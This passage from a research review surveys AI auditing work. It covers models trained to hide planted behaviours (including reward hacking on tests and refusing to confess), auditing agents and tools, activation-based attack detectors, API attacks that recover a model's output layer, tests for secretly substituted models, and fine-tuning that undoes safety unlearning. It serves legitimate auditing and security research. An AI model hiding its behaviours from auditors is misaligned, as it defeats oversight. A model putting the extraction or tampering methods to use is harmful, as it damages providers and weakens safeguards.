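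Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore had another language model extract confessions from them, rewrote the replies to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for half the models and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for the rest. KTO also treats the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it reduced confessions further. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

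A later check found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs had mistakenly taught models to write the user's next message instead of a reply. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

### The investigator and its tools

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditor with an investigator agent, a language model that carries out an audit by itself. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a separate model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each of the 56 models with each set of tools, which gave 896 runs per set.

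The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Chat is enough for an obvious habit like flattery, which appears in replies to everyday questions. Three other tools also return only text, but give the agent more control over what the model continues:

- In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. It might start with "Secret goal description:" and let the model finish.
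- In text completion, the model receives raw text with no sign that it is in a conversation. Given the word "Dear", it writes a letter, which may drift towards subjects from its training.
- In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The model that favours Anthropic's researchers invents users who say they work at Anthropic.

Each of the three also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which the agent could give a second model a hint about what to look for. The second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results together. Another tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program that had already tested the test model in 106 standard scenarios.

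The white-box tools worked on the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation *a* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

*a* ≈ Σ<sub>k</sub> *f<sub>k</sub>* *d<sub>k</sub>*.

Each *d<sub>k</sub>* is a direction, called a feature, and most of the strengths *f<sub>k</sub>* are zero. Features have short labels based on the text that activates them, so an auditor might see that a feature labelled "AI regulation" is active when nobody has mentioned the subject. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. The logit lens is a cruder tool that applies the model's last calculation to an earlier layer's activations to show which tokens the model would have favoured at that point.

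The steering tool showed the agent a normal reply and a steered one side by side. For "honesty" steering, Sheshadri and colleagues recorded the activations for an honest and a dishonest answer, took the difference, and added 0.75 times that difference to the activations at layer 40. They built a second steering direction the same way from prefilled replies that tended to bring out confessions.

### Which tools helped

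Averaged over all 56 models, the agent found the hidden behaviour at these rates:

| Tools | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat with basic prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat with Petri's summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat with scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat with scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat with scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat with honesty steering | 22.3% |

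The three best tools in the benchmark were scaffolded versions of tools that gave no benefit in their basic form. Both versions need the same access to the model, so the gain came from trying many varied prompts.

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and been trained not to confess with SFT alone. On these models, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% with the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained on transcripts, the tools made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%). On models trained not to confess with KTO, the agent did worse with white-box tools than without them, by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on transcripts.

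The query tools' lead also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document-trained SFT models and 82.6% with document-trained KTO models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, and the four groups of models are the same size, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. Text completion suits document-trained models unusually well because they can write more documents like the ones they learned from. On transcript-trained KTO models, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with chat alone, and none of the twelve improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

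The agent found some behaviours often with one tool and rarely with another. Using chat alone, it found the document-trained SFT model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance, asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. None of the white-box tools helped it find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, it found this favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained SFT model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

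### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool can produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their transcripts suggest several causes.

The agent often made poor use of the tool it was given. In two thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill the test model's reply, it often started with words that the model would probably have chosen anyway.

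Some tools also drew the agent away from methods that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. This helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. The agent recognised a model that defers to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its success on a model with strong views about animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Honesty steering did more damage because steered models often produced false confessions, and the agent spent its time on these.

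The agent also failed to guess correctly when it had relevant evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grows more excitable as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. An auditor who already knew the answer would have recognised both clues, so measuring whether a tool's output contains relevant evidence can overstate how useful the tool is.

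A better investigator might close some of the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents improve, and their figures for white-box tools partly reflect how well Haiku 4.5 could use long, noisy output.

### How far the comparison supports query access

The benchmark's tools differ in more than access. The sparse autoencoder, the activation oracle and the logit lens returned results only for 50 fixed, general prompts, while scaffolded tools could try 100 new prompts at a time on a subject the agent chose. An activation oracle applied to those prompts might have done better. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 models trained against confession with SFT alone, so the settings may have suited the KTO models less well.

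None of the white-box tools retrained the model, either. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) added one that did in *Introspection Adapters*. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama, then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. When they attached the adapter to the *AuditBench* models, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the older white-box tools. Their baselines differ from *AuditBench*'s corrected figures, which put scaffolded text completion at 58.0%, so it isn't clear that the adapter is ahead. The result does show that access to the weights can support a tool about as good as the best query tools.

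The adapter worked less well on behaviours that were already in the model before the adapter was trained. In a test with two such behaviours, the share of replies that described them fell from 22% to 8% for one and from 26% to 10% for the other. An auditor of a new model would often face this harder case, with no clean earlier version to start from.

Some of the "black-box" tools also need more access than the public gets. User sampling and text completion require control over the markers that separate speakers' turns, which chat services normally insert automatically. Prefilling was once routinely available to Claude's paying developers, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for keeping replies in a fixed format. Anthropic's developer reference now warns that some models don't support it and return an error. A developer could easily enable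 these controls for an outside auditor without revealing any weights, but an auditor with an ordinary account may have only the chat tool, with its 35.5% result.

Even the best rate supports only a weak claim when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that an auditor starts with even odds that a model has a hidden behaviour, and can check each guess and discard the wrong ones. If the tools find a hidden behaviour with probability *s*, then after one unsuccessful run the chance that the model has one is

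(1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*).

With a success rate of 58.0%, this probability is about 30%. For transcript-trained models with KTO, where the tools averaged 22.2%, it is about 44%, only slightly below the auditor's initial 50%. Real auditors also have to decide whether there is anything to find. *AuditBench* told its agent that there was, so its success rates don't measure how often an agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

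### Behaviours that nobody planted

Training a model intensively on one behaviour may leave traces that a habit acquired naturally would not. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models of about a billion weights one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

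The white-box tools' results still varied widely with the method used to plant the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly. The rate fell to 16.3% when Szablewski and colleagues trained fresh models on those models' replies, which passed the quirk on in more natural text. It was 10.8% in models where they had worked the quirk into the original developer's own training data, which is probably closer to how a real habit arises. Most of the successes also depended on comparing the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. The models are tiny and their quirks trivial, but the results give a reason to expect white-box tools to do worse on natural behaviours than *AuditBench* suggests. The experiment doesn't show whether query tools' success rates would fall as much, because the researchers chose models whose quirks were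 hard to spot in ordinary replies.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that no one had planted. They collected odd replies that models gave to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

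They turned such experiments into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could then consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a third tool that describes activations in words. For both target models, none of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result, so it isn't explained by Claude being a weak investigator.

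Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because narrow training leaves signs of a subject that is absent from the prompt, so an auditor can search the activations for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is often in the prompt itself, and the tools' output includes it without linking it to the behaviour. When an edit changed the behaviour, the third tool's output explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

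Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding an unknown behaviour, though, and in this test anyone with query access could learn the effect by making the edit. The test also excluded steering and any tool that changes the weights. Its results are evidence against three ways of reading activations, but they don't establish what other white-box methods could do.

One method that changes the weights has had some success with natural behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, started from the idea that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has it in some form. They fine-tuned models on open examples of a suspected behaviour, but updated only a random fraction *p* of the weights that they would usually train. They then divided the behaviour's score by the score after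 full fine-tuning:

*R* = *e*(*p*) / *e*(1).

If *p* is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. At values in between, a high *R* suggests that the model already had the behaviour. The method distinguished seven models in the smaller version of *AuditBench* from their original model, even when the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviour.

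Kane and colleagues then tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. With 5% of the adjustable weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which a large automated search of prompts had failed to find in the model. That search had found the false claims about code, so the researchers were checking their method against an answer they already had from query access. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before writing examples of it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

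### What internal traces add to a behavioural record

Activations might be more useful for spotting attacks than for finding habits. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MECHAUDIT-40*, ran 40 published attacks on five open-weight models. The attacks fall into eight categories of five, including optimised suffixes such as GCG, persuasion over several turns, poisoned documents and backdoors. For each attack, the researchers compared the model's activations on an attacked prompt, *h<sup>a</sup>*, with those on a clean version of the same task, *h<sup>c</sup>*. One of their two measures of the shift at each layer was

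*d* = 1 − (*h<sup>a</sup>* · *h<sup>c</sup>*) / (|*h<sup>a</sup>*| |*h<sup>c</sup>*|),

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. They reduced the shifts to eight numbers per model, such as the average and the depth of the peak, and used them to guess the category of an attack that they had left out of the calculation.

These internal traces gave the right category for 82.5% of the attacks, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among eight equal categories. The behavioural record alone, using only how often each attack succeeded and how often the model refused, gave 85.0%. Combining the two also gave 85.0%, so adding the traces did not improve on the record. In a test of 40 attacks, the difference between 82.5% and 85.0% is one correct answer, so the traces and the record performed about equally well.

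Activations are more practical than success rates for warning an operator about a single request, because they are available before the model starts responding, while a success rate takes many completed attempts to measure. Guo and colleagues built a detector that uses activations from the end of the prompt. It caught 81.1% of attacks of kinds absent from its training, with false alarms on 0.70% of harmless prompts. When they withheld a whole category from training, it still caught 78.1%.

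False alarms would outnumber real attacks in a service where attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 requests were attacks and the same rates held, the detector would catch about 81 of them and raise about 700 false alarms. Guo and colleagues tested only attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked sound in tests of that kind. An alert means only that the prompt resembles an attack. The model may still refuse it, so an operator has to read the reply to find out whether it did.

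## What an API reveals about the model behind it

People who test a commercial model usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes prompts from other software and returns replies. Unlike researchers who plant behaviours in a model and then audit it, these testers can't see what runs behind the API. In March 2024, two research groups showed that some APIs revealed precise facts about a model's internals. Auditors can use similar clues to check whether a provider is running the model it advertises.

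### How scores reveal a model's width

By the last step of its calculation, a language model has reduced the prompt to a single list of numbers, the hidden vector *h*. It multiplies this by a fixed matrix *W* to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *W h*.

The number of entries in *h* is the model's hidden width, which is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The first Llama models had widths of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

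Consider a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E. The rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 3), so the score for D is twice the first hidden number minus the second. Three prompts might give these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
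| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | −5 |

An attacker who sees only the scores can work out that the third row is the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two rows, because every pair of hidden numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The five scores therefore vary in only two independent ways, instead of the five possible if they were unrelated, so the hidden width is 2.

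Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this observation into an attack on commercial models. The attacker collects score lists for more prompts than the model's width and counts how many of the lists are independent. Because of rounding errors, the lists are never exact mixtures of each other, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a set of lists and measures how much the lists vary along each. The variation drops sharply after the last real direction. The count was within one of the true width for five of the six open models tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

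The same decomposition gives the attacker the matrix *W*, but only up to an unknown transformation. For any invertible matrix *G*,

*W h* = (*W G*)(*G*<sup>−1</sup> *h*),

so a model with the matrix *WG* and hidden vectors *G*<sup>−1</sup>*h* would produce the same scores. Doubling every number in the toy model's *W* and halving every hidden vector, for example, would change nothing in the five right-hand columns of the table.

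### From five log-probabilities to a layer of weights

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned full lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens, for example to block unwanted words. Together, these two features were enough to recover the scores.

Let *R* be the token that the model would normally choose, and *i* a token too unlikely to appear in the top five. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to the score of *i*, which lifts it into the top five, and reads off both log-probabilities, *y<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>R</sub>*. Then

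*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z<sub>R</sub>* = *y<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>R</sub>* − *B*.

Each query gives four scores relative to *R*, so scoring a full vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. An attacker who wants only the model's width can stop after scoring slightly more tokens than that width.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting *W* |
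|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. To protect the weights, the researchers chose not to run the extractions whose costs are marked as estimates.

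Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and did publish a width estimate for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their data pointed to a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the count. From this they inferred that the model probably had about 7 billion active parameters. The guess may be right, but the convention is weak evidence for it, since babbage-002's confirmed width of 1,536 isn't a power of two.

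The attack did not reveal the rest of the model. It relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, and the earlier layers include non-linear steps that block the same method. In a web post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the same researchers say that a direct extension to the whole model is probably impossible. An attacker could not run GCG with the last layer alone, because GCG needs gradients computed back to the prompt. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer. Their result matters more as proof that a service can leak exact weights through ordinary queries.

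### How providers responded

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted queries that combine a token bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered a token bias, so its API was not vulnerable.

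An attacker who can adjust token biases can recover the model's token scores even from a service that returns only text. The attacker raises the bias on a token until the model picks it, and the bias needed equals the gap between that token's score and the top token's. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) described this search, and Carlini and colleagues later reduced it to about 3.7 queries per score by testing many tokens at once.

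Adding the same number to every token's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic no query can reveal that number. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that rounding in computer arithmetic does reveal it. In the 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at 32. The score pairs (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) give identical probabilities, but an attacker can add biases that push the first pair just past 32 and leave the second just below it. The sums then round differently, so a different token gets the highest score.

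Chen and Gong could recover a pair of original scores in at most 52 queries if they knew the rough range and the service always picked the top token. They also extracted the whole output layer of a small public model from its output tokens, up to the usual transformation. A provider can prevent this by subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias.

### When query access becomes grey-box access

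A customer who can see log-probabilities has what Casper and colleagues call grey-box access, even if the provider describes its service as a black box. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used just 20 log-probabilities from a single call to identify the number format in which a model computes its scores. They found a 32-bit format in GPT-4 and a 16-bit one in GPT-4o.

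A fine-tuning service that reports the training loss also reveals average log-probabilities, because the loss is normally the average of −log *p* over the tokens in the customer's examples. Customers choose those examples, so they can measure the probability the model assigns to a particular passage, even if the chat service returns only text.

A customer who can recover scores from the tuned model can also learn about how it was trained. In the toy example, every row of scores is a mixture of two basic rows. Finlayson and colleagues call the set of all such mixtures the model's "image", which depends only on *W*. If training changes the scores but not the image, the service has not changed the last layer. A change in only a few directions suggests that the service trained a small set of added weights. Carlini and colleagues also suggest that customers could study a fine-tuning service this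 way, but neither group tested it on a commercial service.

Finlayson and colleagues think providers should consider leaving the leak open, because the image also works as a signature that identifies the model. For one small open model, they could match a list of scores to the exact training checkpoint that produced it. Providers that restrict access to log-probabilities and token biases to protect their weights also remove some of the best tools outsiders have for checking which model they are using.

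### Checking whether the model is the same one

An audit of one model is weak evidence about a service that runs another. Providers can save money by switching to a smaller model or by quantizing the advertised one (storing its weights with fewer digits). They may also fine-tune it or change its settings without telling anyone. Asking the model to identify itself is not a reliable check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models rarely reported their own size or precision correctly, and that an instruction in the system prompt could make them identify themselves as a different model.

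Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of replies statistically. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same token. If *P* is the trusted copy and *Q* the API, the difference between them is

*D* = *S*(*P*, *P*) + *S*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2*S*(*P*, *Q*),

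where *S* is the average number of matches between a reply from one source and a reply from the other. Suppose that replies are 50 tokens long, and that two replies from the trusted copy match in 12 places on average, two from the API in 14, and one from each in 10. Then *D* = 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. To judge whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate *D*. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as high, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

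With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even on prompts unrelated to the training data. It detected every swap between models of different families, but it detected some swaps within the Llama family only about three quarters of the time.

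Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, where an endpoint is a single model offered by a single provider. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and 11 endpoints failed. A failure shows that the replies came from a different distribution, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be another model, quantization or a fault in how the provider samples tokens.

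### Where these tests fail

A dishonest provider can use a different model for some replies and the real one for the rest. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a quantized Llama model with replies from the original, and once the quantized share fell to 20%, Gao's test did no better than chance. On smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from the quantized version. Providers can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

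*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a test intended to make partial substitution harder to hide. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test needs only one API reply per prompt. The auditor generates about 100 replies with a trusted copy of the model and uses that copy's probabilities to rank the API's reply among them. If the models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to land at any rank.

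Honest providers make detection harder because they don't all run a model in the same way. They choose different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is), penalise repeated words and add default system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, designed a test that tolerates this variation. It runs the claimed model on each reply and calculates how surprising the reply is:

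*E* = Σ<sub>t</sub> (*s<sub>t</sub>* − *H<sub>t</sub>*) / √(Σ<sub>t</sub> *V<sub>t</sub>*).

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is −log *p* for the token at position *t*, and *H<sub>t</sub>* and *V<sub>t</sub>* are the mean and variance *s<sub>t</sub>* would have if the claimed model chose the token itself. An honest provider's settings tend to shift *E* for all replies together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings the average *E* close to zero. The auditor then counts the replies with *E* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

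With 200 requests to each of 26 apparently honest endpoints, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Gao and colleagues' older test and the rank-based test had no statistical power once Mei and colleagues had adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. However, that comparison relies on the company's own adaptations of the older tests.

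The new test still missed some close relatives of the claimed model. When a version of Qwen3.6-27B was substituted for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, and users asked for long replies with default settings, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies substituted. It also missed heavily quantized models when replies were short. Both failures might matter to a safety auditor, because a refusal rate measured on one model may not hold for its substitute.

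More requests would help with rare substitutions, but there is a limit that no statistical method can avoid. If a provider swaps a random fraction *ρ* of its replies, the chance that *n* requests include no swapped reply is

(1 − *ρ*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If an API sends 1% of requests to a different model, about 13% of 200-request audits would never reach that model, so even a perfect detector would miss the swap.

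### Closed models and changes over time

These tests compare an API with a trusted copy of the model. Outsiders have no such copy of GPT-5 or Claude, but they can compare a reseller's API with the developer's own. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services used across 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven of the endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares replies to chosen prompts with those of known models.

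On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Some harmfulness scores were lower than the official model's and others were higher, in some cases nearly double. Published jailbreak results from these services may therefore describe a different model from the one named in the paper's title. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that a fingerprint match supports a claim about a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

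An auditor can also detect changes to the model behind a closed API by comparing its replies with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that a one-token prompt and the log-probabilities for a one-token reply are enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. Many services don't provide log-probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the returned tokens. It looks for prompts on which the top choices are almost tied, because a slight change to the weights can then change which token ranks first. This method performed about as well as grey-box methods, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next-cheapest black-box test.

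Such a method can show an auditor that the model has changed since the audit, but the auditor would need to red team it again to find out whether the change affects safety. To check that the public got the same model on the day of the audit, the auditor would also need replies collected through an ordinary customer account.

Hardware could provide a firmer guarantee. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can certify which code and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced total output by less than 3% when handling 64 requests at once. But the provider has to install it and publish a way to check the certificates, so an auditor must negotiate for this guarantee and can't obtain it by sending queries.

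### The model and the system around it

An API audit tests the whole service, including the model, even when the weights are certified. The service may add a hidden system prompt, screen requests and replies with separate classifiers, or send different requests to different models. Mei and colleagues audited an endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt. Their test raised an alarm in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of audits with long ones, although the endpoint was running the advertised weights as far as anyone knows.

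Recovered scores can narrow down the cause of a change but may not identify it. In Finlayson and colleagues' method, a change in the scores but not the image indicates either a new hidden prompt or fine-tuning that left the last layer untouched. With text alone, an auditor can't tell a filter's refusal from the model's own. The difference matters because a filter on the provider's servers doesn't stop someone who has stolen the weights, and the provider can loosen it overnight without changing the model.

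Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that an endpoint that passes their checks in one period may fail them in the next. A red team's result is also limited to the period tested. If testers sent 5,000 harmful requests to an API in the first week of June and it refused 4,990, they can report that the service refused 99.8% of them that week, with the settings they used. They would need the provider to switch off its filters and hidden prompts before they could say how the model behaves by itself, and they would need to test again to say that the result still holds in September.

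## Dangerous knowledge that prompts miss and fine-tuning recovers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filters and hidden prompts that protect a commercial API. Some researchers have therefore tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself through "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a finished model lose one subject, such as the biology behind weapons, and keep the rest. Unlearning is hard to check with prompts because a model that has lost a fact can give the same replies as one that still has it but no longer states it. Che and colleagues checked 65 models both with prompts and with "model tampering", their term for changing a model's activations or weights.

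### Measuring what a model has forgotten

The test was WMDP-Bio (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 0.25. The questions cover laboratory methods and virology that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. One is about which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

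A high score on a multiple-choice biology test doesn't prove that a model could help someone build a weapon, and a middling score may not even reflect much knowledge of biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%.

Unlearning can also lower the score by damaging the model in general, so Che and colleagues calculated an "unlearning score" that penalises this. If *W* and *W′* are the WMDP-Bio scores before and after unlearning, and *V* and *V′* are averages of three tests of general ability, the unlearning score is

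*U* = [(*W* − *W′*) − (*V* − *V′*)] / (*W* − 0.25).

A model that falls to the level of guessing on WMDP-Bio and loses nothing else gets 1, and the original model gets 0.

All the models started as Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods, using 1,600 biology passages for the model to forget and up to 1,600 ordinary passages for it to retain. They saved eight versions of the model at intervals during each method's training, which gave 64 models, and added one that other researchers had published.

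Representation Rerouting (RR) had the highest unlearning score. It trains the model so that a dangerous passage produces activations at right angles to the ones it used to produce, which is meant to scramble the information in them. RR is also the technique behind Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains the model to write about the subject as if it knew nothing, came second.

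### Five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks

The five prompt attacks added text to the questions. GCG and AutoPrompt used gradients to choose the text, and BEAST used the model's token probabilities. In a version of PAIR, another language model wrote the text and revised it after seeing the results. The fifth attack used a manually written introduction that presented the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key.

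The six tampering attacks changed the model itself:

- Two attacks worked on the numbers inside the model as it read the prompt. One altered the lists that stand for the tokens, and the other altered the activations at the fifth layer.
- Pruning removed the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least.
- Three attacks fine-tuned the model. One trained every weight on biology papers, and another trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) on the same kind of text. "Benign" fine-tuning also used LoRA, but on Wikipedia articles.

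Each attack had to use the same added text or the same change to the model for every question. Otherwise, an attacker could push the model towards the right letter on each question separately, and the score would rise whether or not the model contained any knowledge of biology.

These are the WMDP-Bio results for the version of each model with the highest unlearning score:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
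|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Tampering restored about 91% of what RR had taken off the score (0.40 of 0.44) and everything that ELM had. A tester limited to prompts would have seen the RR model score 0.26, rising to at most 0.28 under five attacks, and would naturally have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The same tester would have recommended RR over ELM, because ELM's score rose to 0.38 under attack, which showed that some knowledge remained. Anyone who downloads either model can tamper with it, so for an open release the tester's conclusion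 about RR would be wrong and the preference for RR would hardly matter.

Prompts failed to recover the dangerous knowledge from the RR model even though the tester had more than query access. GCG and AutoPrompt need the model's weights to compute gradients, but they use those gradients only to choose the words of a prompt.

### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. They also list runs of 25 and 50 steps, so some of the highest scores may have taken more than 16. But their shortest attack, a single step on 64 passages, raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

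Fine-tuning can teach a model the answers to a test, but in that attack it much more likely removed whatever was blocking knowledge still in the weights. The 64 training passages came from harmless biology papers and had at most 512 tokens each, or about 33,000 in all. A model could hardly learn a quarter of an expert virology test from so little text on other subjects. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result for a model unlearned with RMU, which scrambles activations on dangerous text. Fine-tuning that model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities.

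Tampering also took little compute. Che and colleagues report that, in their set-up, GCG used 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes to find its text, while fine-tuning used 1 to 16.

TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), which was trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks, was the exception, scoring only 0.36 after the best tampering attack. However, the TAR model could barely write fluent text. It scored 0.12 on a test of long answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. The knowledge may have been harder to recover because the model had lost so much of its other ability too.

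### Using tampering to predict prompt attacks

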